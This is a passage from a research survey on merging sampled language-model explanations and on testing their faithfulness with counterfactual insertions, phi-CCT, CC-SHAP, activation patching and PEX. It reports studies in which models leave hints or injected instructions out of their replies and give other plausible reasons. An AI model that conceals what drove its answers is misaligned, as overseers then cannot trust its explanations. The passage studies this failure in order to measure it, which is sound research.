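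The result also depends on which text is sampled. Reasoning models write a thinking trace and then a reply to the user, and the reply often leaves out things that are in the trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studied 10,506 cases in which a hint changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, words from the hint appeared in the trace but not in the reply, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. In Young's keyword count, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B referred to the hint in 93.0% of its traces and 0.0% of its replies. Merging 20 of its replies would probably produce an explanation that omits the hint, even though almost any one of the traces would have mentioned it.

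### What happens when researchers resample

How much merging helps at an average mention rate of 25% depends on how the mentions are spread across questions. If every question has a rate of 25%, 20 samples for a question will almost certainly contain at least one mention of the hint. If the model always mentions the hint on a quarter of the questions and never on the rest, even a merged text that keeps everything will mention it on only 25% of the questions, however many samples are drawn. Young ran each question only once with each hint, so the results can't be used to tell these cases apart.

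Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, drew 128 samples per question to find out. They define faithful@k as the chance that at least one of $k$ samples mentions the hint. If $n$ samples switched to the hinted answer and $c$ of these mention the hint, then

$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

where the average runs over the questions. For a question with 40 switched answers and four mentions, the value is 10% for one sample and 88% for 16. This is also the chance that a merged text would include the hint if it kept every claim from $k$ samples.

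When the hint was the opinion of a Stanford professor, faithful@k for the small model Gemma-3-4b-it rose to nearly 0.9 with 16 samples, while two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in the metadata or in a pattern of black squares, extra samples made almost no difference for any of these three models. A larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, improved with all the hints, but most with the professor's opinion.

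Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many chains that leave out a hint are incomplete rather than unfaithful. However, their judge was poor at recognising mentions, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. False positives are a particular problem for faithful@16 because a single one makes a whole set of 16 chains count as faithful. If the judge wrongly detected a mention in 5% of chains, faithful@16 would reach 56% even if no chain mentioned the hint. The flat curves for the other hints suggest that the judge did not make this error for every hint, but the exact height of the rising curves is doubtful.

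Even if the value of 0.9 is correct, it would support only the most permissive kind of merging, because faithful@16 requires just one mention in 16 samples. A majority rule would discard something mentioned only once.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at post-hoc explanations in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked models to list, for instance, the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and Einstein appeared in over 99% of the lists. Next, they inserted a sentence into the model's thinking trace telling it to leave him out, with either an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups have misused his name). This removed the expected item from most lists. They then asked the model why it had not mentioned Einstein and counted how often the reply gave the inserted reason.

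They repeated this 100 times for each of 50 questions. The table gives the average share of replies that disclosed the reason, with the lowest and highest share for any question in brackets:

| Inserted reason | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 1.0% (0–24%) | 5.1% (0–29%) | 17.9% (0–48%) |
| Plausible | 14.2% (0–80%) | 35.3% (1–91%) | 70.9% (16–99%) |

With the extreme reason, every model had at least one question on which none of its 100 replies disclosed what had happened. Any method of selecting or merging those replies would give a false account. The models gave other reasons, such as covering a variety of fields, and a procedure that looks for consensus could well find one among them.

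The averages may understate disclosure somewhat, because Hao and colleagues seem to have put the question to every sample, including lists that still named Einstein. The wide ranges matter more for merging because they show that the chance of finding a mention depends heavily on the question. A calculation from the average rate therefore overestimates what extra samples will recover.

Finding a shared omission requires comparing inputs. Arcuschin and colleagues automated this search by having a language model read some of the inputs and suggest factors that might affect the decision. The system then writes versions of each input with and without the factor, and tests whether the decisions differ more than chance would explain. Of the factors that pass, it reports those that the tested model cites in at most 30% of the responses where the decision flipped. Across seven models and three tasks,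 the search found known influences such as gender and ethnicity, and less obvious ones such as fluency in Spanish. Most of the effects in hiring were around three to five percentage points. An influence of that size changes few decisions, so an explanation that omits it may be wrong only for the few applicants whose outcome it changed.

### Majorities that contradict themselves

Counting claims one at a time can produce an incoherent text even when every sample is coherent. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (Christian List and Philip Pettit, 2002) studies the general problem in groups of people who vote on connected propositions. In a similar case with three chains of thought instead of three voters, all three accept the rule that the company should interview an applicant if, and only if, she meets both the support and the technical requirements.

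| Chain | Meets the support requirement | Meets the technical requirement | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each chain follows the rule, but the majority text is inconsistent. In it, she meets both requirements, anyone who does should get an interview, and she should not get one. List and Pettit proved that no voting rule, majority or otherwise, can guarantee a complete and consistent result for every possible set of coherent votes if it treats all voters alike and all propositions alike.

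One option is to vote on the requirements and derive the answer from them, but the merged text would then explain a "yes" when most of the chains answered "no". Another is to settle the answer first and merge only the chains that reached it. That leaves chains 2 and 3, which disagree about both requirements, so no reason has a majority. Selecting either chain gives a coherent explanation but hides the disagreement.

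Fixing the answer beforehand doesn't remove the problem. Suppose that the model has rejected the applicant, that the job has three requirements, and that three post-hoc explanations each name a different one as missing:

| Explanation | Support experience | Networking certificate | Weekend availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has it | Has it | Lacks it |
| 2 | Has it | Lacks it | Has it |
| 3 | Lacks it | Has it | Has it |
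| Majority | Has it | Has it | Has it |

According to all three explanations, she failed a requirement, but according to the majority text, she met every one. A check that compares claims in pairs would miss this, because any two of the claims are compatible.

A higher threshold can prevent such contradictions. Suppose that $m$ claims cannot all be true together. A coherent sample contains at most $m - 1$ of them, so their shares add up to at most $m - 1$, and at least one claim has a share no greater than $(m-1)/m$. Any threshold above that value therefore excludes at least one of them:

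$$\tau > \frac{m-1}{m}$$

A strict majority is enough to avoid keeping two claims that contradict each other. The table with three chains involves four claims (the two requirements, the rule and the rejection), so it needs a threshold above 75%, which only the hiring rule meets. Raising the threshold to avoid contradictions therefore loses more of the reasons.

A better solution in the second case is to count what the claims imply. All three explanations imply that the applicant fails to meet at least one requirement. The merged text could include this conclusion and note that the explanations differ on which requirement it is. None of the merging studies described earlier measures how often claims with majority support are inconsistent with one another, so it is unknown how large the problem is in practice.

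### Reporting agreement beside the text

The sentence "She holds a networking certificate" looks the same whether three of five samples support it or all five do. The simplest fix is to print the counts, as with the 20 chains about the job applicant, of which 12 favoured an interview on three different grounds and eight favoured rejection.

Sometimes a single number is more convenient. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, compared three measures of agreement among answers. One is the share of the most common answer, and another is its lead over the runner-up. The third uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the votes are spread. With $p_a$ for the share of answer $a$ and $K$ for the number of different answers,

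$$C = 1 - \frac{-\sum_a p_a \log p_a}{\log K}$$

The three measures can give very different impressions of the same samples:

| Votes among 20 samples | Share of the top answer | Lead over the runner-up | Entropy measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 8 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 12, 2, 2, 2 and 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Lyu and colleagues drew 40 samples per question on nine sets of reasoning problems and tested how well each measure predicted whether the winning answer was correct. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 50% scores 0.25. For GPT-4, the three measures scored between 0.114 and 0.119, compared with 0.154 when the model stated its confidence in words and 0.181 when it gave a percentage. Three to five samples were enough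 for a noticeable improvement.

That is evidence about answers, and a high share does not show why the model chose the winning answer. The result may also hold less well for newer models, since Althoubi found that wrong answers match more often when models reason at length.

A measure for explanations has to compare the reasons. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* proposes one for the chains that reach the winning answer. If there are $K$ such chains and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the claims of chains $i$ and $j$, from 0 to 1, then the stability of the reasoning is

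$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} d_{ij}$$

As a simple illustration, let the distance between two chains be 0 if they have the same main reason and 1 otherwise. The 12 chains for an interview give three main reasons (in five, four and three chains), so only 19 of their 66 pairs share one, and their stability is 0.29. The eight chains for rejection all give the same reason, so their stability is 1. The interview side wins the vote, but its chains agree much less about why. The proposal includes a plan to test it on mathematics problems and a warning that samples can share a misconception, but no results.

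In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju did test whether agreement between explanations goes with faithfulness. They compared an original chain of thought with five more samples at a temperature of 1.0 and, separately, with the chains for ten paraphrases of the question. A second model judged whether two steps entail each other. For chains with $N_a$ and $N_b$ steps, of which $M_a$ and $M_b$ have a match in the other chain, the agreement is

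$$\frac{M_a + M_b}{N_a + N_b}$$

If one chain has three steps, the other has two, and two steps match, the agreement is 4/5, or 0.8.

To measure faithfulness, Tanneru and colleagues cut the chains short and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. If it often did, the rest of the chain had probably mattered little. Higher agreement went with higher faithfulness for four of the five question sets. But this test gives one figure for a whole set of questions, so the comparison has only five data points. The comparison therefore cannot show that an explanation with 90% agreement is more faithful than one with 60% agreement on another question from the same set.

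Question difficulty could also produce part of the pattern. Explanations of correct answers agreed more than explanations of wrong ones, so easy questions may raise agreement for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. The study used 100 questions from each set and older GPT models, so its results justify investigating agreement further but not relying on it. Asking the model how confident it was in its explanation worked worse. The stated confidence averaged 94.46% and varied too little to separate good explanations from bad ones.

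### Rerun stability

Agreement describes the samples within one run. Rerun stability describes the final text, and specifically how similar it is when someone repeats the whole procedure on the same input. To measure it:

1. Hold the input, the answer, the model and all settings fixed.
2. Run the procedure several times, drawing new samples each time.
3. Split each final explanation into claims and match those with the same meaning.
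4. Compute the similarity of every pair of final explanations, for instance with the formula above, and take the average.

Repeating only the final selecting or merging step on the same samples shows how much of the variation comes from that step. Running the procedure with a single sample gives the baseline needed to tell whether combining made the result more stable.

The choice of similarity measure can hide instability. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) examined a method that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to a prediction. Repeated runs gave different explanations of the same prediction by the same model. These explanations could look stable on measures that compared the sizes of the numbers, even when the top-ranked features changed. Comparing free-text explanations by their embeddings could hide instability in the same way, since two explanations of an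 interview may have similar embeddings but give different main reasons.

Majority merging should be stable for claims that are far from the threshold and unstable for those near it. If a claim survives one run with probability $q$, then two runs agree on whether to include it with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

If 60% of explanations make a claim, a majority vote over 20 samples keeps it about 76% of the time, so two runs agree on whether to include it only 63% of the time. With 100 samples, they agree about 95% of the time. A very stable result can still omit a real influence. Only 25% of explanations mention the promotions, so two runs of 20 samples almost always both leave them out, and they agree 99% of the time.

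Li makes the general argument that the majority interpretation becomes more stable as the set of explanations grows, and uses it to explain why the quality of predictions and explanations levelled off in experiments. This plateau is only indirect evidence of stability, because two merged texts can score equally well and give different reasons. Li's explanations also differ from independent samples about one decision, because they are repeatedly revised descriptions of patterns in data.

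*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) measured the stability of single explanations. Models guessed who wrote each of 200 texts and gave their evidence, judging each text three times. The evidence overlapped at 0.94 for Google's Argon and 0.93 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, where 1 is perfect overlap. The decisive factors overlapped less, at 0.79 and 0.72. A merged text that lists the evidence may therefore be more stable than one that identifies which piece mattered most.

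In the same study, agreement across runs did not guarantee a correct answer. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5.2, judged a set of Reddit comments five times. It was right about the author every time for 25.0% of the comments and wrong every time for 63.2%. It gave the same answer in all five runs for 32.6%, which implies that it gave the same wrong answer every time for about 7.6%, so a vote over the five runs would also be wrong for those comments.

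No published study appears to measure how stable combined free-text explanations are across reruns. The expectation that combining makes them more stable is based on calculations like the one above and on results for answers and data patterns.

### Consistency across related inputs

An explanation can be stable on one input and still change for no good reason when somebody rewords the question. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, distinguishes "consistency", which is stability across repeated explanations of the same input, from "continuity", which is stability across similar inputs. It notes that few authors explicitly consider consistency.

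One can measure consistency across related inputs by paraphrasing the question or reordering irrelevant details, running the whole procedure on each version, and comparing the final explanations. Some of the differences will come from the new samples, so the baseline should be the similarity between repeated runs on the same input. If that averages 0.85 and the similarity between runs on two paraphrases averages 0.80, the paraphrasing accounts for a loss of only 0.05. The answers also need checking, because an explanation should change when the model's answer does.

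Tanneru and colleagues made this kind of measurement for single chains, using ten paraphrases. Again, there appears to be no such measurement for combined explanations. A study would also need to make changes that should affect the explanation, such as removing the help desk from the résumé. A procedure that always returned "the applicant's background suits the role" would score perfectly on the paraphrases, but it would return the same sentence after the help desk was removed.

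## Testing whether a combined explanation is faithful

Explanations can agree without being faithful, so most faithfulness tests change the input, record the new answer, and check whether the explanation accounts for the difference. Researchers designed these tests for single explanations. Applying them to a combined explanation creates another problem because the combined text is often longer.

### The counterfactual test

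*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the counterfactual test. In one example, a model is given a description of a man in a black suit playing an instrument with a symphony, and must classify how it relates to the phrase "a tall person in a suit". The model answers "neutral", meaning that the description neither implies nor contradicts the phrase. Adding the word "blue" before "suit" changes the answer to "contradiction", but the model's explanation, that a man is not a tall person, doesn't mention "blue".

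The test has five steps:

1. Record the model's answer to the original input.
2. Insert a word or short phrase and record the new answer.
3. Keep the insertions that change the answer.
4. For each of these, have the model explain its new answer, and check whether the explanation contains any of the inserted words.
5. Report the share of explanations that contain none of them. This is the unfaithfulness rate.

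For a combined explanation, the fourth step means repeating the whole sampling and combining procedure on the changed input. Wang and Atanasova made 20 insertions per input when they used the test to compare single, selected and refined explanations. With 20 samples for each insertion, one input can require 400 explanations.

Atanasova and colleagues trained one model to propose insertions that were likely to change the answer, and also tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs. For one of the four systems they tested, the two kinds of insertion together changed the answer on 65.0% of a set of sentence pairs. The explanation left out the inserted words in 53.3% of these cases, which is 34.6% of all the pairs. The share of all pairs also falls when a model's answers are hard to change, even if its explanations are no better. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy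 and Cambria, 2024) reports that for instruction-tuned models, 10% to 70% of a dataset can be inputs where no insertion changes the answer. If these inputs are counted as faithful, a model gets a better score for being robust, whatever its explanations contain.

Passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness. An inserted word may change the answer by making the model rely on a different part of the input, though Atanasova and colleagues expect this to be rare. The test also covers only inserted words. It can show whether an explanation mentions a word added to the applicant's résumé, but not whether the help desk entry already there affected the decision.

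Checking for the exact inserted word may be less reliable for merged texts. One of the study's authors read 800 explanations and found none that paraphrased the insertion, but those came from small models trained to imitate human-written explanations. A model that merges samples rewrites them, and it might turn "blue suit" into "the colour of the suit", which the word check would count as an omission.

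### Why longer explanations score better

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model can get an unfaithfulness rate of 0% by repeating its whole input as the explanation. Such an explanation mentions every influential word, but it also mentions all the rest, so a reader can't tell which ones mattered.

They proposed measuring whether explanations mention influential insertions more often than uninfluential ones. To measure influence, they compare the probabilities the model gives to each possible answer before the insertion, $P$, and after it, $Q$, using the total variation distance:

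$$\mathrm{TVD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

With two possible answers, an insertion that moves the probability of one answer from 49% to 51% has a distance of 0.02, and one that moves it from 1% to 49% has a distance of 0.48. Only the first counts as influential under the original test, because it changes the most likely answer. The correlational test instead measures the correlation, over many insertions, between the distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 means that a mention carries no information about influence.

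The two measures can rank explanations very differently. These are the results for Llama 2 70B when it answered first and then explained:

| Question set | Unfaithfulness rate (lower is better) | Correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, the relation between two sentences | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA, commonsense questions | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE, which of two sentences defies common sense | 70.0% | 0.172 |

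The ECQA explanations have the best unfaithfulness rate and the worst correlation. They tend to be long and repeat much of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not those words affected the answer.

Merging can also make an explanation longer, especially with a low inclusion threshold. A merged explanation may therefore have a lower unfaithfulness rate only because it contains more words.

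### Counting false mentions

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, simplified the correlational test so that it also works for models that don't reveal their probabilities. Their version, phi-CCT, records only whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentions the insertion. Let TPR be the share of answer-altering insertions that the explanations mention (the true positive rate), FPR the share of other insertions that they mention (the false positive rate), and $k$ the number of answer-altering insertions divided by the number of others. Then

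$$\phi = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})}{\sqrt{(k \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + \mathrm{FPR})\,(k(1 - \mathrm{TPR}) + 1 - \mathrm{FPR})}}$$

The unfaithfulness rate is $1 - \mathrm{TPR}$, so it ignores false positives. Across the models and prompts in the study, phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in the original correlational test, and the counterfactual test for 9%.

An invented case shows how much this can matter for merging. Suppose that researchers make 1,000 insertions, of which 100 change the answer, and test both a single explanation and a merged one on each:

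| | Single explanation | Merged explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-altering insertions mentioned, of 100 | 45 | 60 |
| Other insertions mentioned, of 900 | 180 | 405 |
| Unfaithfulness rate | 55% | 40% |
| Phi | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Share of mentioned insertions that altered the answer | 20% | 13% |

Merging clearly improves the unfaithfulness rate, but it halves the information in a mention, as measured by phi. Insertions picked at random would be right 10% of the time, and the words in the merged text are right only slightly more often.

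Phi's own weakness is that it depends on how many insertions change the answer. Suppose short explanations mention 30% of the answer-altering insertions and 5% of the others, and long ones mention 85% and 50%. If 100 of 1,000 insertions change the answer, the short explanations score higher, with 0.28 against 0.21. If 500 do, the long ones score higher, with 0.37 against 0.33, even though the mention rates are the same. In the experiments by Siegel and colleagues, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answers of Qwen2.5-72B on ComVE, and the model appeared more faithful when asked for concise explanations than when asked for comprehensive ones.

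Their second measure, F-AUROC, does not depend on this balance. They ask the same model for explanations using five prompts, four with length instructions ranging from "very concise" to "very comprehensive" and one with no length instruction. For each prompt, they plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate. They add the points for mentioning nothing (0, 0) and everything (1, 1), draw the outer boundary around the points, and measure the area beneath it. An area of 0.5 means that mentions carry no information, and 1 is perfect.

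With only one length, the area is $(1 + \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})/2$ whenever TPR is at least as high as FPR. In the invented case, the area is 0.625 for the single explanation and 0.575 for the merged one. The merged point also lies below the line from the single explanation's point to (1, 1), so a crude program could do better. If it returned the single explanation about 69% of the time and repeated the whole input otherwise, it would mention as many uninfluential insertions as the merged explanation (405) but more influential ones (62 instead of 60).

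Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families, with 20,000 insertions for each of three question sets. Larger models in a family were more faithful, and every measure of faithfulness rose with accuracy. Instruction tuning let users control the length of explanations but did not clearly improve the trade-off between true and false mentions.

Most of the questions tested common sense, where the reason people would expect is often the correct one. A model trained to write plausible explanations could therefore score well without describing its own reasoning. Siegel and colleagues warn that the trend may not hold when a model has an incentive to conceal its reasoning.

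### When counting across samples could help

Merging doesn't have to lower phi. Suppose that each of five samples mentions any answer-altering insertion with a probability of 45% and any other insertion with a probability of 20%, independently of the other samples. These are the same average rates as for the single explanation above. The threshold then has a large effect:

| The merged text keeps a word mentioned in | Answer-altering insertions kept, of 100 | Others kept, of 900 | Unfaithfulness rate | Phi |
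|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five samples | 95 | 605 | 5% | 0.18 |
| At least two | 74 | 236 | 26% | 0.31 |
| At least three (a majority) | 41 | 52 | 59% | 0.36 |
| Single explanation, for comparison | 45 | 180 | 55% | 0.18 |

The majority text omits slightly more of the real influences than a single explanation, so its unfaithfulness rate is worse. But it also omits far more of the irrelevant words, which doubles phi. If a study reported only the unfaithfulness rate, the first rule would look best, even though its mentions are no more informative than those of a single explanation.

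Merging helps only if the samples vary in the right way. If the model mentions the same 45 influential words and the same 180 uninfluential words in every sample, the merged text will be identical under every threshold and no better than one sample. Merging also can't recover anything that every sample omits, like the hints and hidden instructions in the previous section.

Before merging anything, researchers could find out which case applies by recording the share of samples that mention each insertion. If the shares are no higher for answer-altering insertions than for the rest, no inclusion threshold can separate the two groups. If they are higher, varying the threshold gives a series of points for F-AUROC, as varying the length instruction does for single explanations. None of the merging studies described earlier includes this test.

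### A fair comparison

To compare a combined explanation with a single one, a study needs to hold the other differences constant. A suitable protocol would be:

1. Make the insertions and record the answers once, at temperature 0, and use the same answers for every method.
2. For every insertion, including those that leave the answer unchanged, sample one set of post-hoc explanations. Give all the methods this set.
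3. Use one explanation drawn at random from the set as the baseline.
4. Match the lengths, either by giving all methods the same word limit or by asking for single explanations as long as the merged ones.
5. Add a text of the same length made from randomly chosen claims, to separate the benefit of counting claims from the benefit of including more of them.
6. Check for mentions in the same way throughout, and read some of the texts to find paraphrases and words mentioned only to dismiss them.
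7. Report the true and false positive rates as well as phi, with confidence intervals that treat each original input as one unit.

Temperature matters in the first step because a sampled answer can change by chance. If a model chooses between two possible answers and gives one of them 60% of the time, two runs on the same input differ 48% of the time, and these changes could be mistaken for effects of an irrelevant insertion. Siegel and colleagues therefore used temperature 0 throughout. In a study of combined explanations, only the answers can be generated at temperature 0, because the explanations have to vary. If the answer comes from a vote, the vote needs enough chains to remain stable when the input is unchanged.

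The baseline has to be an explanation drawn at random from the same set. An explanation generated at temperature 0 may differ in quality from the sampled ones, as Wiegreffe and colleagues found for acceptability, so using it as the baseline would mix the effects of combining and temperature. It is still worth reporting as a separate comparison, since many users would otherwise get that explanation.

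Insertions into the same input tend to give similar results, so confidence intervals that treat them as independent will be too narrow. Suppose a study makes 20 insertions into each of 50 inputs. If results within an input have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 insertions carry only as much information as about 208 independent ones. Siegel and colleagues account for this by resampling whole inputs (bootstrapping). A study comparing two methods should calculate the difference between them within each resample, because both methods are tested on the same easy and difficult inputs.

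This protocol still has problems. Inserting one word at a time misses reasons that can replace each other, such as the certificate and the help desk, and counts a mention of one as a false positive. Siegel and colleagues also tried using language models to judge whether an explanation treats a word as important. This would recognise synonyms, but early results suggested that it would introduce other errors.

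### Consistent behaviour and inner workings

One objection to all these tests is that they measure consistency between a model's outputs instead of faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank, who raised it, ran eight existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task, to show that the tests don't measure one common property. For Llama 2 7B on e-SNLI, between 1% and 65% of explanations passed, depending on the test.

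Faithfulness results can be arbitrary because the same behavior can count as faithful in one test and unfaithful in another. GPT-2, an old and weak model, hardly changes its answers when the text changes. In tests where a faithful model should keep its answer, such as rewording the chain of thought, it passed on 98% to 100% of the examples in three of the tasks. In tests where the answer should change, such as inserting a mistake into the chain, it passed on 0% or 1%.

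Parcalabescu and Frank also repeated the tests three times for seven of the models. The results varied widely because the models wrote different explanations on each run. A single run may therefore make combining explanations look better or worse only because of the samples the model happened to produce.

Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure, CC-SHAP, that compares how the answer and the explanation depend on the input. It uses Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input words by removing many combinations of words and recording how the prediction changes. CC-SHAP calculates one set of values for the answer and one for the explanation, averaging the second set over all the words of the explanation. It then calculates the cosine between the two sets, which is 1 when the answer and the explanation depend on the input in the same way. For post-hoc explanations on e-SNLI, the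 score was 0.18 for the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B and −0.08 for the untuned version. CC-SHAP varied little between runs, but Parcalabescu and Frank say that it too measures consistency rather than faithfulness, although it comes closer to faithfulness.

One reply to their objection is that many readers need explanations that are consistent with the model's behaviour. If adding a certificate changes the decision about an applicant and the explanation doesn't mention the certificate, the manager will wrongly predict what the model does with the next applicant, whatever happens inside the model. Since consistency is necessary for faithfulness, a failure on a well-designed test still counts against an explanation.

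Another reply is to examine the inside of the model. Yeo and colleagues do this with activation patching, which copies parts of the model's internal state from one run to another. In one of their examples, the model reads that two girls are in a room with blue curtains and has to say whether the curtains are red. The method works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original text and save its activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer.
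2. Change "blue" to "red" in the description, so that the correct answer changes, and run the model again.
3. Repeat this second run, but replace one activation with the saved one from the first run.
4. Measure how much of the original answer's probability returns.

If $p_*(\hat{y})$ is the probability of the original answer after the change and $p_{*,h}(\hat{y})$ is its probability with activation $h$ restored, then the effect of that activation is

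$$p_{*,h}(\hat{y}) - p_*(\hat{y})$$

A large effect means this part of the model carries information that matters for the answer. Repeating the procedure across tokens and layers gives a map of what the answer depends on, and doing the same for the explanation gives a second map. Causal Faithfulness, the measure Yeo and colleagues propose, is the cosine similarity between the two maps.

They tested three sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, on 100 examples from each of three question sets. The smallest untuned model scored between −0.06 and 0.13, and the largest instruction-tuned one between 0.37 and 0.51. They argue that patching is more reliable than the Shapley values in CC-SHAP, which are calculated by removing words, producing inputs the model would rarely encounter. On altered ComVE questions, Shapley values gave the changed words more importance than the rest in 12% of cases,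 compared with nearly 95% for patching.

Patching partly addresses the objection because it shows which internal states affect the answer. But similar maps don't show that an explanation describes those effects correctly. The sentences "the certificate counted in her favour" and "the certificate counted against her" could depend on almost the same activations. The method also requires access to the model's internals and replacement words with the same number of tokens as the originals.

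CC-SHAP and patching are also harder to apply when another model merged the explanations, because the model that made the decision never generated the merged text. Researchers could run the merged text through the original model as if that model had written it, but the resulting map would describe a process that did not take place when the model explained its answer.

### Does the explanation support the answer?

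A simpler requirement is that an explanation should support its answer more than the opposite answer. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 has to explain why a hotel review is truthful and then why it is deceptive. Both explanations cite the review's positive language. Each looks plausible alone, but that language cannot explain why the model chose one answer over the other.

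Their measure, PEX, compares how strongly the model favours its answer with and without the explanation. With $q$ for the question, $a$ for the answer, $\neg a$ for the opposite answer and $e$ for the explanation, it is

$$C(e) = \log \frac{p(a \mid q, e)}{p(\neg a \mid q, e)} - \log \frac{p(a \mid q)}{p(\neg a \mid q)}$$

Suppose that a model gives a review an 80% chance of being truthful, which falls to 60% when its own explanation is added to the input. The score is the change in log-odds, 0.41 − 1.39, or about −0.98. The model still favours the same answer, but the explanation has weakened its support for that answer. Zhao and Daumé treat scores above 2 as consistent, which here would require the probability to rise to about 97%.

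On two collections of genuine and fake reviews, 85.6% of Mistral's explanations, 75.4% of Llama 2's and 61.7% of Yi-1.5's had a negative score. Zhao and Daumé conclude that these explanations are inconsistent and therefore unfaithful. That conclusion may be too strong, because they had trained the models to classify reviews without any explanation in the prompt. Adding one could make a model less certain merely because the prompt is unfamiliar.

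PEX can also be used to select one explanation from many. Zhao and Daumé sampled 80 explanations of each answer, 40 at a temperature of 1.0 and 40 at 1.2, and ranked them by PEX. For Mistral, the highest score averaged −2.1 on hotel reviews and −2.8 on product reviews, so even its best explanations usually counted as evidence against the answer. For Llama 2, the highest score averaged 4.4 on the hotel reviews, so how well selection works depends heavily on the model.

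They used the ranking to train the models to write higher-scoring explanations, but did not test whether the selected explanations were more faithful. They then trained "student" models to imitate the original model's answers from 10 or 20 examples with explanations. Students given explanations from the newly trained models scored 1.5 to 9.7 F1 points higher when predicting answers to new reviews without any explanation. This suggests that the training made the explanations more informative about the model's behaviour, but the test evaluates the whole system and cannot show which individual explanations are faithful.

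PEX suits combined explanations because it works on any text, including one that another model wrote. It has the same problem with length, though, since a text that collects every argument for an answer will probably support it better than a short one. An invented but persuasive reason can also score well. PEX is therefore better at ruling out explanations that don't fit the answer than at identifying the ones that report its cause. The highest-scoring explanation could also change with the wording of the prompt, since Zhao and Daumé found only moderate to strong rank correlations between the three wordings they compared.

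### Does drawing more chains make reasoning more faithful?

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tests whether the number of samples affects faithfulness. The study samples 1, 5 and 20 chains of thought per problem from four models on 100 GSM8K problems, at a temperature of 0.7, and selects the final answer by voting.

To measure faithfulness, Mehta asks each model for the answer again, this time with the final number only and no explanation. A chain counts as faithful if it ends in a different answer from this direct one, because the reasoning then appears to have changed the result. The score is the share of chains that pass:

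| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 chains | Faithfulness score with 1, 5 and 20 chains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 0.540, 0.510, 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.270, 0.891, 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 0.440, 0.476, 0.541 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 0.260, 0.212, 0.217 |

There are several reasons to doubt Mehta's conclusion that the effect of sampling depends on the model. In Mehta's interpretation, sampling makes GPT-5.2 more accurate while its faithfulness stays about the same, and makes Claude Opus 4.5 much more faithful but slightly less accurate because it "overthinks".

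The probe penalises models that can solve a problem without writing out the steps. If a model gets the right answer both with and without the steps, its chain counts as unfaithful, even if the chain describes exactly the calculation the model carried out. Wrong answers can also raise the faithfulness score. In one of Mehta's examples, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, so the correct answer is $10. Five chains gave the answers 10, 12, 12, 12 and 10. If the direct answer were 10, the three wrong chains would count as faithful and the two right ones as unfaithful.

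Mehta takes the probe from earlier work on "early answering", which Parcalabescu and Frank describe as cutting the original chain short before the model answers. Mehta's version instead removes the whole chain and also changes the instruction, so a different answer may be due to the new instruction.

The most serious problem is the jump for Claude Opus 4.5. Because the chains are independent, the model cannot know whether it is producing one chain or the third of five. If $F_i$ is 1 when chain $i$ passes and 0 otherwise, the expected score is the same for any number of chains:

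$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i\right] = \mathbb{E}[F_1]$$

More chains make the estimate more precise but should not move it from 0.270 to 0.891. Chance cannot explain the difference either, because with 100 problems and one chain each, a score of 0.270 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.36. "Overthinking" would require the model to reconsider its earlier chains, which it cannot do when each chain is sampled independently.

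The scores also conflict. With one chain, Claude was right on 78% of the problems, and only 27% of its chains differed from the direct answer, so the direct answer was right on at least 51%. If the direct answers stayed the same and about 78% of the new chains were right, at least 29% of those chains would have matched the direct answer, and the score could not have exceeded about 0.71. So something besides the number of chains probably changed between the runs. Failed requests are one possibility, since a missing or unreadable direct answer could count as different from every chain.

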